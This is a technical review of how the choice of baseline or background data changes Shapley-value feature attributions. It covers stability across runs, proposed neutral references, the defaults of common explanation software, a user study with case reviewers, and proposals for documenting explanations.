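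Hwang and colleagues warn that measuring only the distance between two sets of attributions can hide such disagreement. They compared each distance with a threshold, the distance expected from a random model that distributes a fixed total of 0.4 among the features. With 100 background rows, almost no pair of runs exceeded this threshold on any dataset. However, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.125 for Give Me Some Credit, where only 6.7% of people have the outcome being predicted. With a threshold that high, the test would probably miss large relative changes in the attributions for a low-risk borrower, so it is weak evidence that those attributions are stable.

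#### How much of the variation comes from the background

On German Credit, the software could sample only 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions, and the researchers couldn't fully control that sampling. When they used all 790 training rows as the background in every run, the top three features still differed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons for the two neural networks, so the choice of rows can't explain those differences. On the other datasets, Kernel SHAP had enough evaluations to cover every coalition, so the background is probably the main source of the disagreement, although Hwang and colleagues don't claim to have isolated it.

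For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, raising the number of random background rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced disagreement about the top three features from 49% to 19%. The square-root rule implies that the error in the attributions fell to about a quarter of its earlier size, so the rankings improved more slowly than the attributions. On Diabetes, using the whole training set removed almost all the disagreement.

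Retraining the model also changed the explanations. On the two small datasets, it generally changed them more than a new background did, and on the two large ones it changed them less. Explanations could be unstable even when the model was highly confident in its prediction.

Conditional Shapley values also varied between runs, because the software estimates the conditional averages from random draws. On the Diabetes dataset, repeated runs gave the same top three features in 84% of comparisons with the conditional version and 77% with the marginal version. On a dataset with 278 features from heart recordings and other patient data, the top three were the same in about 20% of comparisons, although the software limited each explanation to ten features.

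Hwang and colleagues recommend that analysts report the results of several runs instead of relying on one. Five runs with 100 random rows each take about as much computation as one run with 500. If the software evaluates every coalition, averaging the five runs gives almost the same result as using all 500 rows together. Merrick and Taly's formula would then give an interval for each attribution from the single larger run, while the separate runs show more directly how often the ranking changes.

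#### Stable answers to a different question

K-means centres gave nearly the same attributions in every run. To check whether these were also close to the intended values, Hwang and colleagues computed reference attributions with the full training set as the background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons for k-means, 16% for compressed samples and 6% for random rows. Across all the models on this dataset, the average distance from the reference attributions was 0.026 to 0.051 for k-means and 0.006 to 0.010 for random rows. The decision tree figures are the most reliable, because some neural networks' own outputs differed between the compared runs.

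Hwang and colleagues argue that the background is part of what an analyst is estimating. On this view, random and compressed samples both approximate the attributions for the training data, while k-means gives the attributions for a different distribution of cluster centres. They therefore describe differences in attributions as divergence from a reference rather than error.

The example with f = x₁x₂ shows that the mathematical point is correct. But analysts usually choose k-means to save time, and few want to compare an applicant with cluster centres. When k-means is a substitute for the full data, the divergence is an error, and the close agreement between runs makes it harder to notice.

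### Equal numbers of deaths and survivals

Analysts sometimes deliberately change the mix of outcomes in the background data. In medical data, the outcome of interest is often rare, so a random background contains few cases of it. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, propose a background in which half of the patients died. They tested it with a neural network using 21 variables from MIMIC-III, where 8.8% of patients died. Two of the researchers also worked on Yuan and colleagues' study.

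The balanced background moved heart rate, lactate and systolic blood pressure up the ranking, and moved anion gap (a blood measurement), temperature and creatinine down. Blood urea nitrogen and age stayed in roughly the same places. Liu and colleagues also plotted each patient's attribution for a variable against the variable's value and marked 14 points that didn't fit the trend, such as an older patient whose age seemed to push the prediction in the wrong direction. Most of these points fit the trend when the balanced background was used, which Liu and colleagues interpret as the removal of noise.

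Balancing does more than remove noise, however. Write φ(died) for a variable's average attribution against patients who died and φ(survived) for its average against survivors. Since marginal attributions are averages over references, the two backgrounds give

$$\phi_{\text{original}} = 0.088\,\phi(\text{died}) + 0.912\,\phi(\text{survived})$$

$$\phi_{\text{balanced}} = 0.5\,\phi(\text{died}) + 0.5\,\phi(\text{survived})$$

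The original and balanced mixes define different targets, and the balanced mix has a higher reference prediction. As with the two groups of loan applicants, if a patient's predicted risk lies between the two reference predictions, their Shapley values sum to a positive number with the original mix and a negative number with the balanced mix.

Liu and colleagues say that an unbalanced background probably overestimates the attributions for patients in the rare class. That is true only if the balanced background is the right comparison. The original mix, in which most patients survive, is the right background for a doctor who asks why a patient's risk is higher than that of a typical intensive care patient. The balanced mix may be more useful for finding what separates patients who die from those who live.

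To test the rankings, they trained new models on only the top few variables from each and measured the AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random survivor. Balancing both the background and the set of patients to explain raised the AUC from 0.733 to 0.747 with three variables and from 0.756 to 0.770 with four. With nine variables, it was 0.812 either way.

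These gains are small. The 95% confidence interval for the full model's AUC was about ±0.013, although comparing models on the same patients can be more precise. The improvement also didn't grow steadily with the share of deaths. With shares of 20%, 30% and 40%, the four-variable models did no better than with the original 8.8%. Yuan and colleagues found that rankings can change from one random background to the next, so separating the effect of balancing from chance would require repeated draws of each mix.

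An analyst can sample by group without changing the target. One method that Hwang and colleagues tested sorts the training rows by the model's prediction, divides them into fifths and draws 20 rows from each. Each fifth keeps its share of the data, so the target stays practically the same. An analyst could also draw equal numbers of deaths and survivals, then give the deaths a total weight of 0.088 and the survivals 0.912. The background would contain enough deaths to estimate their part of the comparison well, and the attributions would still describe how the patient differs from the hospital's actual mix of patients.

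## Attempts to derive a neutral reference

In every case so far, someone had to choose the reference from several mathematically correct options. Some researchers have tried to remove this choice by deriving a neutral reference from the model or its data. One approach defines "neutral" as an input on the border between two decisions, another as a set of values that carry no signal, and a third as a group of real cases with an average prediction.

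### An input at the decision threshold

In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) base the reference on the score at which a model's users change their decision. They call this score the neutrality value. If a lender rejects everyone who scores below 0.5, the neutrality value is 0.5. The researchers look for a reference with exactly that score, so that the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the threshold.

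Many inputs usually have that score. Suppose a model applies the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, to

$$z = 0.1 \times \text{income} - 0.2 \times \text{debt} - 5$$

with both amounts in thousands of euros. The score is 0.5 when z is 0. An applicant with an income of €60,000 and a debt of €20,000 has a z of −3. The table divides this −3 between the two features using three references, all exactly on the threshold.

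| Reference income | Reference debt | Attribution to income | Attribution to debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | €0 | 1 | −4 |
| €75,000 | €12,500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| €90,000 | €20,000 | −3 | 0 |

Izzo and colleagues choose among such points by requiring every feature to be equally favourable compared with the data. A feature that raises the score is set to its pth percentile, and a feature that lowers the score is set to its (100 − p)th. They call the resulting inputs fair baselines. If incomes are spread evenly from zero to €100,000 and debts from zero to €50,000, the fair baseline on the threshold is the second row, with p = 75.

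The search starts at p = 0, where the score is lowest, and raises p in small steps until the score is close enough to 0.5. If the features and the model's output vary continuously, the score takes every value between its lowest and highest as p rises, so some p gives a score of 0.5 whenever the model can output 0.5. Yes-or-no features don't meet this condition, because their percentiles jump from 0 to 1.

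The percentile rule also treats each feature separately. If people with high incomes usually have large debts, few real applicants will have both a high income and a debt as low as €12,500.

#### Networks with several layers

Raising p increases the score steadily only if each feature always moves the score in the same direction. A network with hidden layers generally lacks this property, called monotonicity, because a feature such as income can raise the output of one hidden unit and lower that of another.

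Izzo and colleagues therefore work backwards from the output. Each unit in the network is a one-layer model of the units below it, provided its activation function is continuous and monotonic. They first find values for the last hidden layer that make the output 0.5. Each value then becomes the target for its unit, and they repeat the search one layer down until they reach the input features. A network with two hidden layers of ten units produces 100 references, and one with three such layers produces 1,000. Izzo and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

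They use all these references at once by rewriting the network with copies of its units, so that each copy in the first hidden layer receives its own reference. When income is absent, it can therefore have 100 different values in different parts of the network. The reference no longer corresponds to any applicant, even an imaginary one, so the comparison is hard to describe.

#### The evaluation

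Izzo and colleagues ran experiments on 100 artificial datasets with five independent features each, and on a dataset of credit card defaults with 23 features. They reduced the credit card dataset from 29,351 clients to about 300 because one of their tests was slow. They compared the threshold reference with zeros, feature averages, random rows from the data and the row farthest from the explained input.

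One test removed features and tracked the absolute log odds of the prediction, which are zero when the model outputs 0.5. Only the threshold reference brought them steadily down to zero on all the datasets. But this reference is chosen so that the model outputs 0.5 when every feature takes its reference value, so reaching zero shows only that the search for the reference worked.

In the other test, called ROAR, Izzo and colleagues set the features with the largest attributions to their averages, retrained the model and measured how much performance it lost. Using random rows from the data as the reference did best on the artificial datasets, and the threshold reference did best on the credit card data. They conclude that the two references rank features about equally well. The main advantage of the threshold reference is therefore that its attributions add up to the distance between the model's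 output and the point where the decision would change.

### Values that carry no signal

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Baseline Values for Shapley Values*, want each absent feature to take a value that triggers as few of the model's patterns as possible. A pattern is an effect that appears only when several features are known together. The extra 20 that players A and B earned only together in the first section is a pattern in this sense. In general, the piece of the payoff that belongs to a group S is

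$$I(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

For A and B together, this gives 100 − 60 − 20 + 0 = 20. The Shapley formula divides each piece equally among the members of its group.

The reference can change how many pieces a prediction splits into. Suppose a model multiplies five features, and all five equal 1 in the input. With a reference of zeros, the output stays at 0 until all five features are known, so there is a single piece worth 1. With a reference of 0.5 for every feature, there are 32 pieces worth 1/32 each, one for every coalition, including the empty one. Ren and colleagues prove that m wrong reference values can split a single piece like the first one into as many as 2^m, and most of the new pieces involve fewer features than the original.

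#### The two loss functions

Counting every pattern in a large model is infeasible. Ren and colleagues instead penalise the effects that features have when few other features are known, since these small-group effects multiply when the reference is wrong. They adjust the reference values to minimise one of two loss functions:

$$L_{\text{Shapley}} = \sum_{m}\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]\Bigr|$$

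$$L_{\text{marginal}} = \sum_{m}\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\bigl|\,v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr|$$

The sums run over small coalition sizes m, the inputs x in the dataset and the features i. In the first loss, a feature that adds 1 to one coalition and subtracts 1 from another of the same size has no net effect, while the second loss counts both contributions. Both losses produce an ordinary reference point for baseline Shapley. Learning this point took about an hour for a network with 12 census features and nearly four hours for an image classifier.

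For a linear model, every contribution of feature i is w_i(x_i − r_i), so both losses add up the absolute values of this expression over the dataset. The sum is smallest when r_i is the feature's median, which means that a value carries "no signal" if it is in the middle of the data.

This may help explain Ren and colleagues' census example, in which other references give credit to a capital gain of zero. Most people in the data have no capital gain, so the median is zero. If the learned reference is also zero, capital gain gets no credit in the explanation for a person who has none.

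Merrick and Taly's attribution of −0.70 for zero capital gain was a correct comparison with people who had large gains. Someone who uses zero as the reference can't make that comparison. Ren and colleagues nevertheless treat assigning credit to a missing gain as a fault in the other references.

#### The test against known Shapley values

To check the learned values, Ren and colleagues generated 100 functions of binary features with known correct reference values. One function contains a term that exceeds 0.5 only when x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ is 0. The correct reference values are therefore 0, 0 and 1, each of which keeps the term from exceeding 0.5. The learned values were on the correct side of 0.5 for about 98% of the features.

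On functions from an earlier study, the figure was 87% to 92%, but that test covered only 61 of the 92 features. Ren and colleagues left out features that belonged to no pattern and features whose patterns required different reference values. Real models probably contain many features of the second kind.

They also compared attributions with what they call ground-truth Shapley values. One function includes the term 2.24(x₄ − 0.68), and the explained input has x₄ = 1. The ground truth uses 0.68 as the reference, so x₄ gets 0.72. A zero reference gives 2.24, which they count as incorrect. But the same term can be written as 2.24x₄ − 1.52, which gives no reason to choose 0.68, so the supposed ground truth depends on how the researchers wrote the function.

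For products, Ren and colleagues cite Occam's razor and choose the reference that gives the fewest patterns. The term 1.5x₃(x₄ − 1) is a single pattern if the reference for x₄ is 1, but two patterns, 1.5x₃x₄ and −1.5x₃, if the reference is 0. For x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0, their choice gives each feature −0.75, while the zero reference gives the same total but assigns −1.5 to x₃ and nothing to x₄. Their choice rests on a preference for short descriptions of the model, which a reader who wants to know what x₃ does when x₄ is 0 may not share.

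The comparison with SHAP in this test also seems to contain an error. For the function with the 0.68, the SHAP attributions that Ren and colleagues report sum to about 0.02, but with the feature frequencies they describe, the efficiency property requires a sum of about 2.3.

Another test, on handwritten digits, used decision trees built so that the researchers could calculate the intended attributions. In one version, the learned reference gave the intended value for 96.8% of pixels, compared with 93.0% for a reference of zeros and 93.4% for SHAP. In another version, all the methods scored between 90.8% and 90.9%.

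More than one reference can be best even by the standard of fewest patterns. An example from Ren and colleagues includes two products of three factors each. The feature a enters the first product as a − 0.5 and the second as a + 0.5, and the other four factors each depend on a different feature. A reference of 0.5 for a makes the first product zero, and a reference of −0.5 makes the second zero. If each of the other four factors is 0 at its feature's reference value and 1 for the explained input, which has a = 1.5, the two products add up to 3 for that input. The Shapley value of a is then 0.67 with a reference of 0.5 and 1.33 with a reference of −0.5.

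### Real cases with an average prediction

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, a working paper on the author's own website, uses real rows as references. The paper takes the most basic question to be why the model gave this output rather than its average output. The proposed reference distribution contains only the cases that the model scores at the average:

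$$Q_N = P(X \mid f(X) = f_0), \qquad f_0 = \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Few rows have exactly the average prediction, so the software picks a fixed number of rows close to it. It then shifts this selection up or down the list of predictions until the mean prediction of the selected rows is as close as possible to f₀.

Suppose the average prediction is 0.30, the analyst wants three rows, and the nearest predictions are 0.20, 0.25, 0.28, 0.29 and 0.36. The three closest are 0.25, 0.28 and 0.29, with a mean of 0.273. Replacing 0.25 with 0.36 raises the mean to 0.31, which is closer to 0.30, so the software keeps the second set. The analyst then computes marginal Shapley values against those rows. This method works for both classifiers and models that predict quantities, and it doesn't require monotonicity.

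The full dataset has the same average prediction, so both backgrounds give attributions with the same total, but they divide that total differently among the features. Hentschel objects to the full dataset because its average combines predictions far above f₀ with predictions far below it.

#### The regression example

Hentschel tests the idea on the function f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where the features are independent and standard normal. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction at the mean input, (0, 0), is 1.

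The two features don't interact, so their attributions for any reference distribution Q are

$$\phi_1 = (x_1-1)^2 - \mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[(X_1-1)^2\bigr], \qquad \phi_2 = x_2 - \mathbb{E}_Q[X_2]$$

The table uses these formulas to explain the prediction for (0, 0). The second row uses the averages implied by Hentschel's results for 101 selected rows. All four references have a mean prediction of 2, so each pair of attributions adds up to −1.

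| Reference | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | −1 | 0 |
| Real rows near the average prediction | −0.44 | −0.56 |
| Single point (1.62, 1.62) | 0.62 | −1.62 |
| Single point (−0.62, −0.62) | −1.62 | 0.62 |

The third row is Hentschel's neutral point in the style of Izzo and colleagues, with both features at about the 95th percentile. Hentschel criticises it for being far from most of the data. But the point in the fourth row, at about the 27th percentile, is just as neutral, and inputs near it are about nine times as common. A search that started from low percentiles would find it first. The model has two such points because it isn't monotonic in x₁, which also means that Izzo and colleagues' one-layer method doesn't strictly apply. Hentschel's comparison makes a single neutral point look farther from the data than it has to be, but the change of sign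 between the last two rows supports Hentschel's view that such a point is arbitrary.

With Hentschel's own background, x₂ gets more than half of the −1, even though the input's x₂ is exactly average. The squared term is usually below its mean, so rows with an average prediction tend to have a high x₂, which offsets this. The mean of x₂ among the selected rows is about 0.56. The two features are independent in the full data, but selecting rows by their predictions makes them dependent. Hentschel regards this dependence as structure that the full dataset hides. However, a reader could wrongly take the negative attribution for x₂ to mean that its value is low for the population.

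#### The digit example

For a classifier with ten classes, the prediction is a list of ten scores, and the neutral prediction is the average list. Hentschel trained a neural network on 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits from a set of 1,797. The network classified 98.15% of the test images correctly. The table shows how far each background's mean prediction was from the neutral prediction.

| Background | Number of images | Distance from neutral |
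|---|---|---|
| Black image | 1 | 2.13 |
| Mean image | 1 | 0.83 |
| Random images | 100 | 0.27 |
| Simulated images near neutral | 100 | 0.28 |
| Selected real images | 100 | 0.16 |

The distance describes the average of the 100 images, so it doesn't show whether each image is close to neutral. A network this accurate is probably confident about most images, so few are likely to resemble an average over all ten digits.

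Explanations computed with two random backgrounds of 100 images shared about 92% of their ten most important pixels. The selected background is always the same for a given model and training set because its construction involves no randomness. Hentschel counts this as an advantage, and it does remove one source of disagreement between analysts. But stability isn't evidence that a reference is good, since the black image is equally stable.

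Hentschel also notes that the composite inputs may be unrealistic even though every reference is a real case. For example, an average digit image with half its pixels taken from a clear 7 may not resemble any image in the data. Hentschel treats this as a separate issue that depends on the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values.

### Where the definitions disagree

Using a threshold instead of the average as the baseline can reverse the explanation of a prediction. The LendingClub borrower in an earlier section had a default score of 0.28, and the average was 0.14. Measured from the average, the attributions add up to 0.14, and the borrower looks risky. Measured from a threshold of 0.5, which Izzo and colleagues used in their experiments, they add up to −0.22, and the borrower looks safe. A lender that accepts only the safest 15% of applicants would have a much lower threshold,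 so the software's neutral point of 0.5 would be irrelevant to the lender's decision.

The average prediction depends on the scale used. Suppose two borrowers have default risks of 1% and 50%. Their average risk is 25.5%, but averaging their log odds and converting back to a probability gives 9.1%. An analyst who explains log odds would therefore select different "neutral" borrowers from one who explains probabilities.

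Lu proposes another definition, for text classifiers, that leads to both kinds of neutrality. A replacement word is neutral if seeing it leaves each label as probable as it is overall. To avoid estimating those overall rates, Lu favours replacements that make the model as uncertain as possible, which for two labels means a probability of 0.5. The two aims agree only if the labels are equally common. In the hospital data, where 8.8% of patients died, the first aim would give a reference prediction of 0.088 and the second 0.5.

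Lu's procedure multiplies the prediction without the feature by a weight between 0 and 1 that measures this uncertainty, but leaves the prediction with the feature unchanged. If the model ignores the feature, the two predictions are equal before the weighting but may differ after it. An unused feature can then get a positive attribution even with random replacements, which violates the dummy axiom. The weighted versions scored better in Lu's faithfulness tests.

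The strict hiring model from the second section, which accepts only men who lift well, is a harder test because it outputs only 0 or 1 and so has no borderline cases. Its average output over the ten applicants is 0.5. The table shows each construction's result for the man who lifts well.

| Meaning of neutral | Reference | Attribution to male | Attribution to good lifter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at a threshold of 0.5 | None | | |
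| No signal | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average prediction of 0.5 | No exact match; all ten applicants are equally close | 0.05 | 0.45 |

As p rises, the fair baseline changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), so the output jumps from 0 to 1 and never equals 0.5. Ren and colleagues' rule gives (0, 0), because with that baseline neither feature has any effect until both are known.

Hentschel advises widening the window when few rows have predictions near the average. Here every applicant's prediction is 0.5 away from the average, so a window wide enough to include one applicant includes them all, and the result is ordinary marginal Shapley. Hentschel also recommends reporting the gap between the background's mean prediction and the neutral prediction. That gap is zero here even though no applicant is neutral, so a reader would also need to know how far the individual predictions are from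 the average.

### Whether a question determines its reference

Hentschel's reply to these disagreements is that the three definitions apply to different questions. The paper's appendix says that an analyst who wants to know why a case fell on one side of a threshold should select rows near the threshold instead of the average. For a network that classifies ten digits, explaining why it chose 5 rather than 9 calls for a different background from explaining why it chose 5 rather than 4.

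On this view, a canonical reference exists once the question is fixed. Suppose the borrower asks why the score is 0.28 rather than 0.14. The relevant comparison is with borrowers who scored 0.14, and the attributions then add up to exactly the gap the borrower asked about. Comparisons with people who scored 0.02 or 0.60 explain different gaps, although averaging them may give the right total. The data determine which borrowers scored 0.14 and how common each kind is among them, so two analysts with the same model, population and question should arrive at the same reference distribution.

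Shapley values satisfy the axioms whatever the reference, so a proof that uses only the axioms cannot single out a canonical one. Each of the three constructions has to add its own premise: that features should be at equally favourable percentiles, that the reference should trigger the fewest patterns, or that the references should be real data rows with the same level of output.

Specifying the level is also not enough, because references at the same level can still divide the total differently among the features. All four references in the regression example have a prediction of 2, but the attribution to x₂ is 0, −0.56, −1.62 or 0.62, depending on the reference.

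Hentschel's argument therefore works for a question that specifies both a level and a population, such as "Why is my score higher than that of the borrowers who scored 0.14?" Few people ask so precisely. A borrower who asks "Why 0.28 rather than 0.14?" might mean a comparison with everyone who scored 0.14, with only those in similar circumstances, or with the same borrower if they had fewer new accounts. Hentschel's method uses the first comparison, and Counterfactual SHAP, which compares the borrower with nearby accepted applicants, is closer to the second. Someone still has to find out which comparison the borrower wants, because neither the axioms nor the data determine it.

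## Software defaults, evidence from users and disclosure

If an analyst doesn't choose a baseline or background dataset, the software uses its default. Defaults differ between packages, and sometimes between two ways of using the same package.

### What the software does by default

The SHAP library is an open-source Python package whose main author is Scott Lundberg. When an analyst gives its main interface a model and a table of background rows, the software fills in missing features from those rows, so it computes marginal Shapley values.

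However, the component that fills in the values has a default limit of 100 rows and, according to SHAP's documentation, subsamples any larger table. If the lender's analyst passes in all 50,000 accepted applicants, she compares the rejected applicant with only 100 of them unless she raises the limit. A related SHAP component, which accounts for groupings among the features, has the same limit. With so few rows, chance error can reverse the sign of an attribution, as it did for the hour of the day in the bike rental model.

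Analysts can easily miss this step. CloseChoice (2024), in *improve transparency concerning background samples*, proposed a warning that would state the limit and explain how to raise it. SHAP's *Release notes* list a message about subsampling among the changes in version 0.52.0, from May 2026. The message is logged at the "INFO" level, which Python hides by default, so many users probably still won't see it.

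For tree-based models, SHAP's tree explainer computes marginal Shapley if the analyst supplies a background. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) also describes this as the default in that case. Without a background, the explainer uses the biased estimate of conditional Shapley based on the trees' stored row counts. For the strict hiring tree that splits on gender first, leaving out the background changes the attributions from 0.05 and 0.45 to 0.078 and 0.422. Both pairs add up to 0.5, so an analyst can't detect the change from the total.

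The background also affects which output a user can explain. For a yes-or-no classifier built with XGBoost, the tree explainer explains log odds by default. It can explain probabilities instead, but only with the marginal version, which needs a background.

If the analyst supplies no background data and is explaining at least 50 rows, the R package kernelshap, from ModelOriented, draws its references from those rows, with a default sample size of 200. An analyst who explains only rejected applicants would therefore compare each of them with other rejected applicants, perhaps without meaning to.

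Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a cloud service for explaining models, replaces missing features with the values of a baseline, so it computes baseline Shapley. According to AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*, if the user doesn't provide a baseline, the service calculates one with k-means or k-prototypes, a similar method that can handle categorical features. The baseline is then a cluster centre, which may not match any record in the data.

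Suppose such a method reduced the ten movers to a single centre by taking the most common value of each feature. Most of them are men, but exactly half lift well, so the explanation would depend on how the software breaks the tie. Lifting gets all the credit for the explained man's result if the centre is a man who doesn't lift well, but neither feature gets any if the centre is one who does.

AWS calls the choice of baseline crucial and describes two kinds. An "uninformative" baseline is an average case, while an "informative" one represents a relevant group, such as college applicants with a similar demographic background. The user has to supply an informative baseline, because the service can't determine which group is relevant.

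DataRobot, a commercial modelling platform, measures attributions from the average prediction for the training data, according to its *SHAP reference*. The attributions for a prediction therefore add up to its difference from that average, but they could be either marginal or conditional Shapley values, because both can use it as a baseline. For tree-based models, the platform uses SHAP's tree explainer, which computes a different version depending on whether it is given background data. The reference page doesn't specify whether DataRobot supplies any.

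The scale also varies on DataRobot. For many classifiers, the explainers designed for particular model types give attributions in log odds, while the general-purpose explainer gives them in the units of the prediction. The reference page includes formulas for converting the total back to a prediction. They don't convert the individual attributions, because the effect of a given change in log odds on the probability depends on the starting point.

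| Software and situation | Source of missing values | Version that results |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, more than 100 background rows | A subsample of 100 rows | Marginal |
| SHAP's tree explainer, no background | Training-row counts in the trees | A biased estimate of conditional |
| kernelshap, no background | A sample of the rows being explained | Marginal, within that group |
| SageMaker Clarify, no baseline | A cluster centre | Baseline |
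| DataRobot | Not specified; totals start from the average training prediction | Depends on the explainer and its settings |

### A test with people who review cases

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested whether these differences matter to people who use explanations at work. The researchers, from the University of Porto and the fraud-detection company Feedzai, recruited 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 reviews in total.

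In each review, the participant decided whether a case was a risk. The cases came from five datasets: maternal health, German credit, home equity credit, Adult Income and real card transactions. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model on each dataset.

The screen showed the model's score, the case's data and a bar chart of the four largest attributions, with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". Some cases had no explanation, for comparison. Every version of the Shapley value used the same layout, and participants didn't know which version they were seeing. They rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the explanation as clear or confusing.

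The study covered eight versions, two of which select references by the model's output. The counterfactual version searches for altered inputs that produce a different result. The filtered version uses background rows whose outputs fall in a chosen range, which is like comparing a rejected applicant with accepted ones.

The table gives odds ratios, adjusted for differences between cases and participants. A ratio above 1 means higher odds of a correct decision, a "clear" rating or greater confidence. Accuracy and confidence are compared with showing no explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation.

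| Version | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reference | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean reference | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Product of marginals | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

Participants found explanations that used the product of marginals the clearest and those that used the zero reference the most confusing. If the average explanation were clear half of the time, their odds ratios would correspond to being clear 60% of the time for the product of marginals and 36% for the zero reference. The filtered and uniform versions were also more confusing than average.

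The zero and mean versions both use baseline Shapley and differ only in the reference row, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reference. The odds of a "clear" rating were about twice as high with the mean as with zero.

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The reported standard errors give a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 1.09 for marginal Shapley, so these explanations could have made decisions considerably worse. For the product of marginals, the interval is about 0.81 to 1.74, so a substantial improvement is also possible.

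Participants' confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and mean-reference versions. The researchers see a risk of automation bias, a tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is consistent with this bias, but it doesn't show that the explanations made participants follow the model more often when it was wrong.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* also concludes that the choice of version has no meaningful effect on review time. This holds for the slowest reviews. But compared with no explanation, the median review took about 16% longer with the zero reference and about 11% longer with uniform draws. Judging by the standard errors, neither increase seems due to chance.

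### Whether benchmark scores predicted usefulness

Developers often compare explanation methods with automatic scores, since testing people is slow and expensive. The study computed five scores that describe the explanations themselves:

- Deletion: how quickly the model becomes uncertain when the features with the largest attributions are missing.
- Insertion: how quickly it becomes confident again as they return.
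- Sensitivity: how much the attributions change after a small change to the input.
- Contrastivity: how much they differ between versions of a case on opposite sides of the decision boundary.
- Sparsity: how far a few features account for most of the explanation.

The zero reference had the best deletion score, uniform draws had the lowest sensitivity, and the filtered version came first on the other three scores. Participants found only these three versions more confusing than average, so a developer who relied on any one of the five scores would have picked one of them.

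The researchers also checked whether the scores predicted the ratings of individual cases, after adjusting for case difficulty and the participant's experience. No score was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Participants were less confident with sparser explanations, although developers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

The scores may also favour some references because of how the tests are designed. Sarpong and Commey point out that insertion and deletion scores depend on the values that replace the missing features. For example, a test that replaces features with zeros would tend to favour attributions computed with a zero reference.

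### Limits of the study

Some of the difference between versions may come from approximation. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained a neural network for each version to predict its attributions. They consider these predictions accurate enough to attribute the differences in results to the definitions, but the network's top feature matched that of a more careful calculation in only 63% of cases for conditional Shapley and 53% for the counterfactual version, compared with 80% to 90% for the other six. These two versions also raised participants' confidence the most, so participants may have gained confidence from explanations that often ranked the wrong feature first.

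Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew about machine learning and Shapley values. The participants were also reviewing other people's cases, so their reactions may differ from those of a customer who has just been refused a contract. The researchers add that images and text might give different results, and that their controlled sessions couldn't show how people adapt over time.

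An explanation can also be rated clear without answering the right question. Participants rated the product of marginals clearest, yet it can compare a person with combinations of features that nobody has. Because participants didn't know which reference they were seeing, the study can't show whether knowing would have helped them.

### The Shapley card

Two proposals from 2026 would give readers that information. Pliatsika suggests attaching a "Shapley card" to each explanation, based on the cards developers publish to document their models. The card records the purpose of the explanation, the explained input, the model, the target (the outcome being explained), the reference data, the features, the distributional assumption and any approximation.

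Together, these entries define a game, which the analyst can also write as a question. The card below is for the strict hiring model's marginal explanation of the man who lifts well.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To show the applicant how his result compares with those of everyone who applied |
| Explained input | A man who lifts well, coded (1, 1) |
| Model | The strict model, which accepts only men who lift well |
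| Target | The model's output: 1 for "hire" and 0 for "no hire" |
| Reference data | All ten applicants, weighted equally: five men who lift well, four men who don't and one woman who doesn't |
| Features | Male and good lifter, as separate players |
| Distributional assumption | Missing values come together from one applicant's row, whatever the known values are |
| Approximation | None; the calculation covers all four coalitions and all ten rows |

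The output for this man is 1, which is 0.5 above the average for the ten applicants. Being male contributes 0.05 of that difference, and being a good lifter contributes 0.45.

The distributional assumption needs a full description. Pliatsika's own sample cards list it only as "Independence", which could mean either marginal Shapley or the product of marginals. The product of marginals gives this applicant 0.075 and 0.475, and marginal Shapley gives a different pair, so a reader couldn't tell from the card which numbers to expect.

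The reference entry can be just as ambiguous, since "population" might mean every row or only the 100 that the software kept. If the entry here were "accepted applicants", both attributions would be zero, because all five accepted applicants are men who lift well. Someone who saw the zeros without the card might think that neither feature mattered to the model.

Some researchers would prefer a single standard version, partly because so many options could overload readers and make explanations hard to compare. Pliatsika replies that a standard version also fixes the question being answered, which may not be the reader's question. The explanation still depends on its assumptions when they are left unstated. Even with a complete causal model of the data, someone would still have to choose the comparison group and the outcome to explain.

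### A checklist for published studies

Sarpong and Commey wrote their checklist for authors and reviewers of research papers. It has ten items and covers other attribution methods as well as Shapley values:

- The question: the model and its output, the features and how the study displays them, and the reference.
- The method: the value function, the way of sampling coalitions, the axioms that the method satisfies, and the approximation error with its random seeds.
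- The evidence: a check that the attributions change when the model changes, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses in the setting.

The checklist lists more technical evidence than the card but has no separate item for the purpose of the explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe the checklist as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. They also argue that an attribution's dependence on its reference is a fault only if the researcher doesn't report the reference or claims the result is the only correct one.

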